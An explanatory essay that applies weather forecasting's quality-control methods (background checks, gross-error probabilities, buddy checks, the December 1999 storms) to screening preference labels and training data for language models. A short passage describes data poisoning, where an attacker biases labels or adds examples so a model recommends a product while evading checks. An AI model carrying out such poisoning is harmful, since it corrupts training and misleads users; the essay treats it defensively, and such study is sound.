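# Screening human feedback and training data against a background model: lessons from weather forecasting's quality control

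## Background: forecasts, observations, preference labels and poisoned data

Data assimilation means combining a model's forecast with new measurements to estimate the present state of a system such as the atmosphere. Modern weather forecasts depend on it. Any set of measurements will include some that are wrong, and weather centres have spent decades working out how to catch them. Their main method is to predict each measurement with a short-range forecast and distrust the measurement if the two differ too much.

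Developers of large language models also train them on data that they cannot fully trust, including judgements from paid annotators and ordinary users, and examples from sources the developers do not control. Some of this material is carelessly produced, and a little of it may be malicious. Developers usually have a model that could predict what each new item should look like. Whether the meteorologists' procedure would work for them, and how many correct but surprising items it would discard, depends on how closely the two situations match.

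### The forecast cycle

A forecast has to start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and instruments alone cannot supply one. The *Fact sheet* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) explains that observations have gaps and errors, while a short forecast already contains much of what earlier observations revealed. Forecasters therefore take that short forecast, called the background, and adjust it towards the new observations. The result, called the analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast, which in turn provides the next background. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, repeats this cycle every six hours for its global model and every hour for its UK model.

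The model's state must be converted before it can be compared with an observation. For example, a weather station reports wind speed and direction, while the model stores wind as eastward and northward components. A set of equations called the observation operator calculates what the instrument would read if the model's state were correct. The difference between the actual reading and this predicted one is called the departure, or innovation.

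With one observation o and one background value b, the analysis a is

a = b + w(o − b), where w = σb² / (σo² + σb²).

Here σo and σb are the standard deviations of the expected errors in the observation and the background. Suppose the background is 11 °C and both standard deviations are 1 degree, so that w is one half. A thermometer reading of 10 °C then gives an analysis of 10.5 °C. If the station transmits the same reading with the wrong sign, as −10 °C, the departure is −21 degrees and the analysis falls to 0.5 °C. Holm (2014), in *Variational Quality Control*, a training lecture at ECMWF, explains that this happens because w does not depend on the observed value, so an absurd reading gets the same weight as a good one.

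### The background check

A wrong sign is a gross error, meaning an error from a fault, as opposed to the ordinary measurement noise that σo describes. The standard defence is the background check, which rejects an observation when

(o − b)² > α²(σo² + σb²).

The sum in brackets is the variance the departure should have if nothing has gone wrong, since the variances of independent errors add. The number α sets how many standard deviations the centre will tolerate. In the example, one standard deviation of the departure is about 1.4 degrees, so with α = 4 the limit is about 5.7. The reading of −10 °C fails by a wide margin. But if a cold front had arrived ahead of the forecast, a correct reading of 5 °C would fail too, which would be a false rejection.

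Forecasting centres differ in the details of their screening. In *Tuning of HIRLAM screening and variational quality control*, Lindskog and Sanchez (2008) set a separate limit for each type of observation in HIRLAM, a European regional forecasting system. HIRLAM's *Screening* page describes flags that grade observations as probably correct, probably incorrect or incorrect. *Generic QC Filters*, from the American Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation (JCSDA), includes a variant that also uses a prior probability that the observation is in gross error.

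The background check is one step in a longer screening process. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), which covers the system in operation since May 2026, describes a process that starts with decisions about single observations, including the background check. The system then removes duplicates and thins dense data, and the analysis itself can still reduce the weight of outliers that got through. Some systems add a buddy check, which tests whether nearby observations support a suspect one. According to ECMWF's *Observations* page, the centre receives 800 million observations a day and has 60 million quality-controlled ones available for its forecasts. Thinning accounts for some of the difference, so the difference doesn't measure how many observations were wrong.

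*An adaptive quality control procedure for data assimilation* (Sakov and Sandery, 2017) tests the check at different values of α on a toy atmosphere of 40 variables. All 40 were observed at every step with Gaussian noise and no faults, so every rejection was a false one. At α = 4 the check discarded about 0.0026 observations per cycle and did no harm. At α = 2.8 it discarded 0.19, and at α = 2 it discarded 3.6 of the 40, although Gaussian noise alone would put only about 1.8 beyond two standard deviations. The excess was probably because discarding good observations made the background worse, which then made more good observations look bad. With limits below about 4, the system lost accuracy or drifted away from the truth altogether. Sakov and Sandery note that the observations with large departures were the most valuable in this experiment, because they did most to move the model towards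 the true state.

They then added faults. When observations were dense and one in 200 had a much larger error, the system with the background check had an average error close to that of the fault-free system. When they observed only half the variables, every fifth step, with 4% of the observations contaminated, the system with the check completed only one run, and that run was poor. Some of the observations that differed greatly from the forecast were valid, and the system needed them to keep tracking the true state. So the check is safest where data are plentiful enough that losing a good observation hardly matters.

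### How developers collect and use preference labels

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a person or model judged better, usually as a binary choice (Cai and Li, 2025). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers collect these labels. Annotators typically see both responses side by side and mark a scale, for instance from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary choice before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Many developers buy labels from specialist vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches, and expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches. Others collect judgements from users in everyday conversation. Cai and Li observe that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that these labels lack quality control.

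One use of the labels is to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score r. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log σ(rw − rl), where w marks the winning response and l the losing one. Here σ is the logistic function, not a standard deviation as above.

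Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It trains the language model itself, using this loss for each label:

−log σ( β [ log(p(yw) / pref(yw)) − log(p(yl) / pref(yl)) ] ).

Here p(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y for the prompt, and pref(y) is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the starting point of training. β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in those probabilities. The quantity in square brackets, multiplied by β, replaces the score difference.

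If a reward model scores two responses 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model gives the first response an 82% chance of winning. A label that agrees produces a loss of 0.20, and one that disagrees produces a loss of 1.70. DPO gives the same figures if β is 0.5, the log ratio for the winner is 2 and the log ratio for the loser is −1. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability the model gave the label, which is 0.18 for the agreeing label and 0.82 for the disagreeing one. Here too, the surprising item moves the estimate most. But this gradient can never exceed 1 in size, whereas the thermometer with the wrong sign could shift the analysis by any amount. One absurd label therefore does limited damage, and the danger is many labels that err in the same direction.

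### Carelessness, disagreement and poisoning

An annotator who misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button produces something like a gross error. If these mistakes are random, they partly average out in a large dataset.

Honest disagreement is a separate matter, and it is common. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) quotes earlier work in which people agreed with the collected preferences 76% of the time for summaries, and with each other 73% of the time for general instructions. These figures don't show how much of the remaining quarter is carelessness. That is hard to determine because, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out, annotators differ and there are no ground-truth labels to check them against. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* models label noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. Random swapping imitates carelessness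 reasonably well but disagreement badly, because people who disagree tend to do so consistently.

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of labels or training examples to change what a model learns. An attacker might mark every answer that praises a certain product as the better one, or add example conversations that teach a model to recommend it. These errors all bias the model in the same direction, and the attacker can pick items that look ordinary. The statistics behind σo don't account for this, because faulty instruments such as a broken thermometer don't produce errors designed to get past the check.

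### The two fields side by side

The closest counterpart of a departure is the reward gap. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, defines it as the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. A strongly negative gap means that the label contradicts the model's scores. Other methods in the benchmark use a judge model as the background, which is a language model prompted to score the two responses.

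| Role | Weather forecasting | Preference labels and training data | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A reading from a station, balloon or satellite | A preference label or training example | A label is a bare choice, with no units |
| Background | A short forecast | A reward model, judge model or reference model | The model may have learned from the very labels under test |
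| Departure | Reading minus predicted reading | Reward gap | For a given pair, the background alone sets its size |
| Expected errors | σo and σb, from past statistics | Annotators' error rates and the model's own uncertainty | No ground truth to estimate them from |
| Neighbouring station | A nearby instrument | Another person's label on the same or a similar pair | "Nearby" has no obvious meaning for prompts |
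| Station record | Monthly departure statistics | An annotator's history of departures | Consistent disagreement can be honest |
| Analysis | The corrected state of the atmosphere | The model after training | Ordinary training gives no error estimate with it |

A thermometer can be 21 degrees out, and a departure that large makes a fault nearly certain on its own. A label can only favour one response or the other, so the background's confidence limits how surprising the label can be. If a reward model gives a response an 82% chance of winning, and that figure is right, 18 in every hundred correct labels will go against it. A reward model that overstated the chance would make those 18 look like faults.

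The station record is a closer fit. The Met Office's *Optimising the use of observations in data assimilation* describes how staff use each station's monthly statistics of observation minus background to decide which stations to reject. A company could keep the same record for each annotator. Preference data are harder to place between Sakov and Sandery's dense and sparse experiments, but Lambert calls them sparse relative to the complexity of what they have to represent. That suggests they are closer to the sparse case, in which the check did badly.

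### Three causes of a large departure

A large departure can come from a bad observation, a bad background, or something real that the model cannot represent. Sakov and Sandery give essentially this list, though they separate faulty model equations from a model state that has drifted from reality. The background check cannot distinguish these causes, because each can produce the same departure. ECMWF's *Interpretation of data selection information*, a guide for readers of its monthly station lists, warns that a large difference may reflect a problem with either the model or the observations, and that stations on its exclusion list are not necessarily of poor quality.

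For preference labels, a bad observation is a mistaken or malicious label, and a bad background is a reward model that has learned the wrong thing. Lambert lists several biases common in preference data, including biases toward long answers and flattery. A reward model trained on such labels will learn the same biases, so when an annotator correctly prefers a short, blunt answer, that label will show a large departure from the model's prediction. Rejecting the label leaves the model's error uncorrected. Sakov and Sandery describe an extreme form of this problem in data assimilation, where a background far from the truth can lead the check to reject most or all of the observations that would have corrected it.

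The remaining cause is what meteorologists call representativeness error. The Met Office describes the model's view of the atmosphere as "pixelated". A gust under a small thunderstorm can be real, but a model whose grid squares are larger than the storm can't represent it. The Bradley–Terry model is also coarse, because it gives each response one score for everybody. If 70% of annotators want a brief answer and 30% want a thorough one, the score favours brevity and the minority's labels always look mildly wrong. A forecaster may be right to discount the gust, since the model couldn't use it. But discounting the 30% means deciding whose preferences count, and an error threshold is a poor way to make that decision.

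### Work that joins the two fields

Most published work goes in the other direction, applying machine learning to weather forecasting. Arcucci, Healy and colleagues (2026) collect the views of 35 experts from 22 institutions in *The convergence of machine learning and data assimilation in Earth system science*. Most of their examples are learned models that speed up or replace parts of the assimilation system. The contributions they see data assimilation making to machine learning are more general, such as ways of quantifying uncertainty.

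The closest work to preference labels is *Align-DA* (2025), in which Sun, Fan and colleagues used DPO to improve weather analyses. They used a generative model to produce 32 candidate analyses from the same background, a 48-hour forecast. They scored each candidate on its closeness to ERA5 (ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which served as the truth), the quality of the forecast that started from it, and the physical balance between wind and pressure. Candidates in the top tenth on all three scores became winners and those in the bottom tenth became losers, which gave 4,000 preference pairs. In tests across 2019, with simulated observations at 1% of grid points, the mean squared error of the analysis fell by 2.7% or 4.1%, depending on how the system took in the observations. Training on physical balance alone made the overall error very slightly worse. No person judged any pair, and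 the simulated observations were samples of the truth itself, so the experiment did not test whether a background can expose faulty data.

Nobody appears to have published a direct proposal to apply assimilation-style quality control to preference labels. The nearest precedent is in robotics. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) consider a robot that carries coffee while its user pushes it away from objects such as a laptop. They treat each push as a noisy observation of what the user wants and update the robot's estimate with a Kalman filter, a classic assimilation method. The update takes the difference between the corrected path and the robot's own, called a departure, and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the uncertainty of both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (2019) uses a similar weight to decide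 how far a human correction should shift a robot's action, and *K-Score* (2026) uses a Kalman filter to scale rewards during training. All three use data assimilation's approach to weighting observations. Losey and O'Malley's update rule has no test for rejecting corrections, so a push in the wrong direction gets the same weight as a good one.

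## The Met Office's probability of gross error, and the same sum for a preference label

In the background check, each centre chooses its own limit, α. In 1988 Andrew Lorenc and O. Hammon published a method, used operationally by the Met Office, that replaces the fixed limit with a probability. Forecasters calculate the probability that an observation contains a gross error, and reject the observation if that probability is too high. A developer can do the same calculation for a preference label, although a label provides much less evidence than a pressure reading.

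### The formula

In the 2009 lecture *Atmospheric Data Quality Control and Its Impact on Data Assimilation*, Lorenc introduces the method with two dice. A fair die lands on six 10 times in 60, and a weighted one 58 times in 60. If somebody picks a die at random and throws a six, the chance that it was the weighted die is 58 / (58 + 10), or 85%.

Both good and corrupted observations can depart widely from the background forecast. Lorenc and Hammon assume that a small fraction of observations are corrupted and therefore worthless, and that the rest have Gaussian errors. The prior probability P(G) is the chance of a gross error before anyone looks at the value. If the observation is corrupted, any plausible value is as likely as any other, so its probability density is a constant, k. For pressures spread evenly over a range of 50 hPa, k is 0.02 per hPa.

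If the observation is good, the departure d follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance R + HBHᵀ. Here R is the variance of the observation's errors and B holds the variances and correlations of the background's errors. H is the observation operator in linear form, which converts the background's errors into the quantity that the instrument measures. For a single observation the sum is just σo² + σb², as in the background check. Writing V for this sum, Bayes' theorem gives

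P(G | observation) = k P(G) / [ k P(G) + N(d) (1 − P(G)) ], where N(d) = exp(−d² / 2V) / √(2πV).

As the departure grows, N(d) shrinks very quickly while k stays the same, so the probability of gross error approaches 1.

Under this "Gaussian plus flat" model, a more extreme reading has less influence on the analysis beyond a certain point. In one of Lorenc's examples, the background is 0 with an error variance of 3, and the observation has an error variance of 1. The ordinary formula moves the analysis three quarters of the way to any reading, which gives 3.75 for a reading of 5, 5.25 for 7 and 6.75 for 9. If 3% of observations are in gross error and k is 0.02, the posterior mean for the same readings is about 3.5, 2.2 and 0.1.

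The flat part of the model is a convenience, since a constant density over an unlimited range doesn't add up to one, as Lorenc acknowledges. *Bayesian buddy check*, part of the documentation for marine-qc, a current software package for marine records, avoids this by counting the possible values. If temperatures come in steps of 0.1 °C over a range of 16 degrees, a gross error has a 1 in 161 chance of producing each of the 161 possible values. A more serious problem is the assumption that outliers have nothing to do with the weather. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* reports that this assumption is poor for almost all observing systems, and ECMWF has since replaced the error model for that reason.

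### Setting and updating the prior

The prior comes from experience with each type of observation. *Observation quality control* (Gauthier, 2010) describes one way to estimate it, which is to plot the distribution of past departures on a scale that would turn a Gaussian into a straight line. Good observations follow the line, while gross errors make the far tail deviate from it. The height of that tail gives the rate of gross errors.

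Rejection rates vary a good deal by type of observation. In figures that Gauthier presents, one quality control system rejected 2.7% of pressure reports from land stations, 7.6% of wind reports from ships and 0.7% of temperature reports from one class of aircraft. The rejected reports include some good observations. Gauthier advises centres to re-estimate the error statistics regularly, since every system accepts some bad data and rejects some good.

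A centre can also set the prior for an individual source. The marine-qc documentation recommends using specific information where it exists, such as knowledge that a particular ship is unreliable. Lorenc points out that good stations need their own priors too. A very accurate instrument has a small R, so any given departure looks less likely to be chance. With the same prior as other stations, its reports would be more likely to fail than those of a less accurate station.

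The Met Office then updates the prior in stages. The background check turns it into a posterior probability, using the formula above. Next, the Met Office checks whether one fault has spoiled a whole report. If a station's pressure, temperature and wind all look doubtful, the station may have transmitted the wrong location. The Met Office then compares neighbouring observations in a buddy check, and rejects any that still have a probability of gross error above 0.5.

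JCSDA maintains shared software that performs these steps. By default, its Bayesian background check rejects observations at a probability of gross error of 0.1, which is stricter than the 0.5 used in its version of the Met Office's buddy check. The buddy check pairs observations up to 100 km apart. Their probabilities of gross error usually fall if both depart from the background in the same direction, and usually rise if they depart in opposite directions. This is because a forecast that is too high in one place is probably too high nearby, whereas two independent faults would agree only by chance.

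In a buddy check, a bad observation can make its good neighbours look wrong. Ingleby and Lorenc (1993), in *Bayesian quality control using multivariate normal distributions*, compare ways of handling this. One method finds the most likely verdict for each observation separately, and another finds the most likely combination of verdicts. In their example with two observations, −6 and −8, each with a 4% prior probability of gross error, the first method accepts the −6 and rejects the −8. The second accepts both, a result that rechecking the observations one at a time never reaches. Finding the most likely combination is the better method, but N observations have 2^N possible combinations, so it is impractical for more than a few observations.

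### A pressure reading worked through

Suppose that a station reports a pressure 6 hPa below the background. The prior is 2%, k is 0.02 per hPa and the standard deviation of the observation error is 1 hPa. (These numbers, and those for labels below, are illustrations and not the settings of any real system.)

If the standard deviation of the forecast error is also 1 hPa, V is 2 and N(6) is about 0.000035. The numerator is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the probability of gross error is 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.98 × 0.000035), or 92%, and the Met Office's rule would reject the report.

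If the forecast error is 3 hPa, V is 10 and N(6) is about 0.021. The probability of gross error is now only 2%, slightly below its starting value. Only the estimate of the forecast's accuracy has changed.

| Assumed forecast error | Probability of gross error at 6 hPa | Departure at which it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hPa | 92% | 5.1 hPa |
| 2 hPa | 8% | 7.8 hPa |
| 3 hPa | 2% | 10.7 hPa |

Setting the probability to 50% and solving for d turns the method back into a background check, with

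α² = 2 ln[ (1 − P(G)) / (k P(G) √(2πV)) ].

This gives an α of 3.6 for a forecast error of 1 hPa and 3.4 for an error of 3 hPa, so the method mostly agrees with the rule of thumb of "about four standard deviations". It also provides a reason for the limit and a way to adjust it for each source. With a forecast error of 1 hPa, a departure of 5 hPa has a 43% probability of gross error if the prior is 2%, and 80% if the station's record justifies a prior of 10%.

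But no choice of prior can make up for a bad value of σb, and σb is hard to get right because it changes with the weather. Gauthier gives the example of a forecast that puts a low-pressure system in the wrong place. Winds circulate around the low, so a station on the other side of it from where the forecast implies may correctly report a wind from nearly the opposite direction. Lorenc warns that a centre that ignores such changes in σb can reject good observations in high-impact weather. Cummings (2011), in *Ocean Data Quality Control*, likewise says that rejecting extreme but valid ocean data can mean missing an important event. Forecasters can estimate the current σb from the spread of an ensemble of forecasts, or from how badly all the observations in an area fit the background.

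### The same sum for a label

Now suppose that annotators produced 5% of a company's preference labels by clicking at random. For a certain kind of pair, the reward model predicts that 98% of good labels would favour response A. The company then receives a label that favours response B.

Random clicks land on B half the time, so corrupted labels for B make up 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 of all labels on such pairs. Good labels for B make up 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. The probability that this label is corrupted is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.019), or 0.57.

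If the reward model should have given A only an 85% chance, the probability of a good label for B is 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425, and the probability of corruption drops to 0.15. As with the pressure reading, the result depends on the background's estimate of its own accuracy.

The probability of corruption also depends on what the corrupted labels look like. An attacker, or an annotator who has the instructions backwards, might reverse every label and so choose B 98% of the time, which raises the probability from 0.57 to 0.72. With the 85% figure, it rises from 0.15 to 0.23. The meteorologists' flat k amounts to assuming that corrupted labels are random clicks, which is too lenient if somebody is trying to do damage.

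If the company deletes every label for B in a batch of 10,000 from such pairs, it removes 250 corrupted labels. It also removes 190 good ones if the reward model's 98% is right, or 1,425 if the true figure is 85%. Another 250 random clicks landed on A. Comparison with the background cannot find them, but they do little harm because they match the choice most good annotators would have made.

### What a label lacks

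The formula shows how much evidence is lost because a label, unlike a pressure reading, cannot be wrong by a larger or smaller amount. In the example with a forecast error of 1 hPa, a departure of 6 hPa is about 570 times as likely from a corrupted observation as from a good one. Gauthier shows a drifting buoy's report with an error of 10 hPa. For a departure of that size, the ratio is about five billion, so the prior hardly matters.

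When the reward model gives A a 98% chance, a label for B is only 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 times as likely from a random click as from a good annotator. To match the ratio for the 6 hPa departure, the reward model would have to give A a 99.9% chance, and that probability would have to be accurate. If 5% of labels are random clicks, a label for B is more likely than not to be one only when the reward model gives A more than about a 97.4% chance.

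If a reward model strongly favours A, an annotator's rating of "B much better" contradicts it more than "B slightly better" does. A developer who keeps these ratings can therefore recover some of the lost magnitude and have something closer to a measured departure.

The weather formula also separates two parts of the uncertainty, because V is the sum of an observation part, R, and a background part, HBHᵀ. With a binary label, a reward model's 98% combines the two. It could mean that 2% of people prefer B, or that everybody prefers the same response and there is a 2% chance that the model has picked the wrong one.

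The distinction doesn't matter for a single label, but it makes a large difference in a buddy check. For example, a second annotator might also choose B. If 2% of people prefer B and the two annotators act independently, the second label gives no information about the first, whose probability of corruption stays at 0.57. If the 2% is instead the chance that the model is wrong about everybody, the second label is strong evidence that the model is wrong here, and the probability falls to 0.06. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes reward models that could help with this. They give upper and lower bounds on each preference probability, which show how much uncertainty comes from training on limited data. These models are the closest equivalent in this field to a forecast that comes with its own σb.

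### How well calibrated are the backgrounds?

A background model is calibrated if events it gives a 98% chance happen 98% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by stated probability, find the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

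Judge models are mostly poorly calibrated, and their errors are mostly toward overconfidence. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has the measurement closest to the example above, on 490 pairs. In the top bin, the judge gave its answer token an average probability of 0.98, but the response it favoured won only 61% of the time. Replacing 0.98 with 0.61 lowers the probability that a contrary label is corrupted from 0.57 to 0.06. When the researchers asked the judge to write out a probability, the top bin averaged 0.88 and the favoured response won 76% of the time, so the judge was still overconfident, but less so.

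Errors in the test labels could explain only a small part of such a gap. If 5% of the labels were random clicks, a perfectly calibrated prediction of 98% would match the labels 95.6% of the time.

Larger comparisons give similar results. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Tian, Han and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct. When the models stated their own confidence, calibration errors ranged from 12 percentage points for the best to 74 for the worst. GPT-4o was right about half the time, with a calibration error of 39 points. Tian and colleagues note that people who filter data with such a judge will keep flawed items and discard valuable ones. Stronger judges than these 2025 models now exist, but progress may not have solved the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests 15 frontier models on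 answering questions instead of judging, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better.

JudgeBench is deliberately hard, and its pairs have right answers. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) included about 10,000 pairs labelled with ordinary human preferences, which are closer to the labels a developer would want to screen. On these pairs, six judges that stated their confidence in words had calibration errors between 0.12 and 0.20. The same judges had errors below 0.08 on RewardBench, an easier benchmark. The paper explains that a judge that habitually claims near-certainty looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right. A developer who checked only RewardBench could easily overestimate how well calibrated a judge would be on ordinary preferences.

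Reward models vary widely in their error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 26.7% on RewardBench for its baseline, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two models trained to predict probabilities over grades of quality. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models on the newer RewardBench 2 and found that calibration correlates strongly but imperfectly with accuracy. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because a small mistake in these tasks ruins the whole answer.

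A background model's accuracy limits how often it can justify rejecting a label. If 5% of labels are random clicks, a label that contradicts the model is more likely bad than good only when the model's confidence in its preferred response is 97.4% or more. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models with human choices on real user prompts. On general prompts, the public model picked the human winner 60% of the time and the proprietary one 74%. A calibrated model's average confidence in its preferred response equals its accuracy, and that confidence is never below 50%. A calibrated model with 60% accuracy could therefore reach 97.4% confidence on at most about a fifth of pairs, and one with 74% accuracy on at most about half.

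### Recalibration and its limits

Much of the overconfidence is easy to remove. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested an open judge model whose confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23.5 to 40.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Dividing the model's log-odds by a single fitted number, called a temperature, reduced the calibration error to between 3 and 6 points without changing any verdict. A similar procedure for *WildReward* (2026), a family of reward models, fits a scale and an offset for the score gap on half of a test set, and the error on the other half is under 3%. Radharapu and colleagues instead trained a linear probe to predict from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict was correct. This reduced the errors on human preferences to between 0.04 and 0.09, but made the judges too cautious on RewardBench.

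In the sum above, a temperature of about 2.2 turns 98% into 85%, which lowers a label's probability of corruption from 0.57 to 0.15. But fitting the temperature requires labels that are known to be good and come from the right kind of task. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Another approach, used in *Judging with Confidence* (2025), is to reward the judge during training for probabilities that match the distribution of people's preferences, so that a 70–30 split should produce an answer near 70%.

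A background with no calibration error on average can still be wrong where it matters. In an example from Thies and colleagues, a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on two equally common kinds of day, and it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. The forecasts look perfectly calibrated overall, but the stated probability is wrong on every day. A σb that is right for the year as a whole but too small in a storm has the same problem.

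Some errors in reward models depend on the kind of response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judgements on responses altered to show a particular bias. The gap between the models' preferences and people's was smallest for added structure, at about 15%, and larger for jargon and vagueness.

Suppose the reward model gives A a 98% chance of being preferred on all 10,000 pairs in a batch. The true chance is 99.5% on 9,000 of them and 85% on the other 1,000, where people disagree more. The average is 98%, so the model passes a calibration test. If 5% of labels are random clicks and the company deletes every label for B, it will delete about 185 good labels, about 143 of them from those 1,000 pairs.

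## The European storms of December 1999

A background that is usually accurate can still be badly wrong on a particular day. On 26 and 27 December 1999, two violent storms crossed western Europe, and short forecasts from several weather centres underestimated their strength or misplaced them. Ships and ground stations measured the storms correctly, but their readings were so far from the forecasts that automatic checks rejected many of them. As a result, the analyses also showed the storms as too weak.

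The German Weather Service named the storms Lothar and Martin. According to *Christmas 20 years ago*, a retrospective by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, 140 people died in the two storms and the clean-up. Lothar was small and fast, and crossed France in less than 12 hours. Martin, which was larger, reached the French coast a day later.

ECMWF's model could produce such storms. Buizza and Hollingsworth (2002), in *Storm Prediction over Europe using the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, checked its forecasts of Martin for 00:00 on 28 December. The forecast made six and a half days ahead was within 4.3 hPa of the correct central pressure and 169 km of the correct position. The one made two and a half days ahead, which should have been better, was out by 23 hPa and 904 km. Other centres' models also predicted the storms several days in advance, but their later forecasts no longer showed them.

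### Correct readings that failed the check

As Lothar passed Rouen, in northern France, the pressure fell by almost 26 hPa in three hours and then rose by 28 hPa in the next three. *Three extreme storms over Europe in December 1999* (Ulbrich, Fink and colleagues, 2001) reports that ECMWF's automatic system rejected the Rouen observations for 06:00 UTC on 26 December, along with several other extreme readings. It adds that forecasting centres produce analyses to make good forecasts, so an analysis need not contain the observed extremes.

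Météo-France, the French weather service, forecast Lothar well 30 and 18 hours ahead and produced a precise last-minute analysis. It did less well with Martin. Geleyn, Banciu and colleagues, in *The operational 4D-Var data assimilation system of Météo-France*, attribute part of the failure to the background check, which rejected too much crucial data. The low in the model had drifted away from the real one by a distance comparable to the storm's small radius. The model therefore had much higher pressure at the true centre than instruments there were reporting, and the check treated the reports as faulty. At noon on 27 December the operational analysis had a low of about 988 hPa. When Météo-France reran the case with its next assimilation system, the low was about 974 hPa and in a better position.

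The new system used 4D-Var, which takes in observations as a continuous sequence, so the model can follow a fast storm from one report to the next. 4D-Var did not fully solve the problem, since ECMWF had used it since 1997 and still had trouble with both storms. When Geleyn and colleagues started the same forecast model from three different analyses, the forecasts of Martin from ECMWF's analysis were as poor as those from Météo-France's old system.

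ECMWF had the same problem years later with ERA-Interim, a reconstruction of past weather. For 18:00 on 27 December, the background check rejected most of the pressure readings near Martin's centre. They included the lowest reading, 963.5 hPa, which Holm notes was supported by neighbouring stations. ERA-Interim's pressure at that station was at least 13 hPa too high, and its storm was too far east. People who checked the French observations by hand found that all of them were correct.

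The limit that these readings failed was reasonable for ordinary days. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* gives the expected errors of an automated pressure reading and of the forecast as about 0.5 hPa each. The standard deviation of the departure is then about 0.7 hPa, and a limit of six standard deviations is about 4 hPa. An earlier paper, *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010), puts the limit at about 6 hPa. Near the centre of an intense storm, a short-range forecast can easily be wrong by more than either limit.

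### How fixed statistics enforce themselves

In 1999 centres generally took σb, the expected error of the forecast, from averages over long periods and large areas. Dee, Rukhovets and colleagues (2000) point out in *An adaptive buddy check for observational quality control* that a check based on such averages "tends to enforce those very statistics". Whenever the weather varies more than the averages allow, the check removes the observations that would have shown the extra variation.

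If a centre expects departures to have a standard deviation of 1 hPa and rejects everything beyond 2 hPa, it loses 4.6% of its good observations on a normal day. If a storm doubles the true standard deviation to 2 hPa, the centre loses 32% of them. The remaining observations have a standard deviation of about 1.1 hPa, close to the 1 hPa the centre expected, so anybody who looked only at the accepted data would conclude that the statistics were fine.

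The damage also carries over from one cycle to the next, as in Sakov and Sandery's experiment, because an analysis without the storm's lowest pressure readings produces a worse background. The check therefore rejects the most observations when the forecast is worst, which is also when forecasters have the most to gain from them.

Dee and colleagues recommend comparing the share of observations that the check flags with the share that the statistics predict. A persistent difference suggests that the assumed errors are wrong, and an occasional jump in the flagged share may mean that the forecast is exceptionally poor or that an observing system has broken down. In January 2000, the statistics predicted that NASA's system would flag about 4.5% of observations. It flagged 9.4% of pressure readings from land stations, mainly because converting readings from high ground to sea-level pressure produces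 more large departures than a Gaussian distribution predicts. It flagged only 0.27% of one set of satellite winds because their assumed errors were too large.

### The adaptive buddy check

Dee and colleagues designed a check for NASA that estimates the right tolerance from the observations themselves. It works on one region at a time, in four steps.

1. Flag as suspect every observation whose departure is more than two expected standard deviations. The check doesn't reject anything yet.
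2. Use the departures of the unflagged neighbours to predict the departure of each suspect.
3. Compare the size of the neighbours' departures with the size that the fixed statistics predict, and widen or narrow the tolerance accordingly.
4. Readmit every suspect that lies within three rescaled standard deviations of its prediction. Count the readmitted observations as neighbours and go back to step 2. When a round readmits nothing, reject the suspects that remain.

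Like the Met Office's buddy check, step 2 relies on the correlation between forecast errors at nearby places. Let y be the list of the neighbours' departures, S the matrix of their expected variances and covariances, and c the list of expected covariances between the suspect and each neighbour. Then

predicted departure = cᵀ S⁻¹ y, with variance v − cᵀ S⁻¹ c,

where v is the suspect's own expected variance. The rescaling factor s in step 3 comes from

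s² = yᵀ S⁻¹ y / m,

where m is the number of neighbours. If the neighbours vary as much as expected, s is close to 1. The tolerance is 3s times the standard deviation of the prediction.

The adaptive check only tests whether a suspect observation is compatible with its neighbours. It doesn't need a prior probability of gross error or an assumption about what faulty readings look like, as the Met Office's method does. If the statistics are correct, about 0.3% of good observations would fail a limit of three standard deviations. Dee and colleagues warn that this figure isn't the probability that a rejected observation is faulty.

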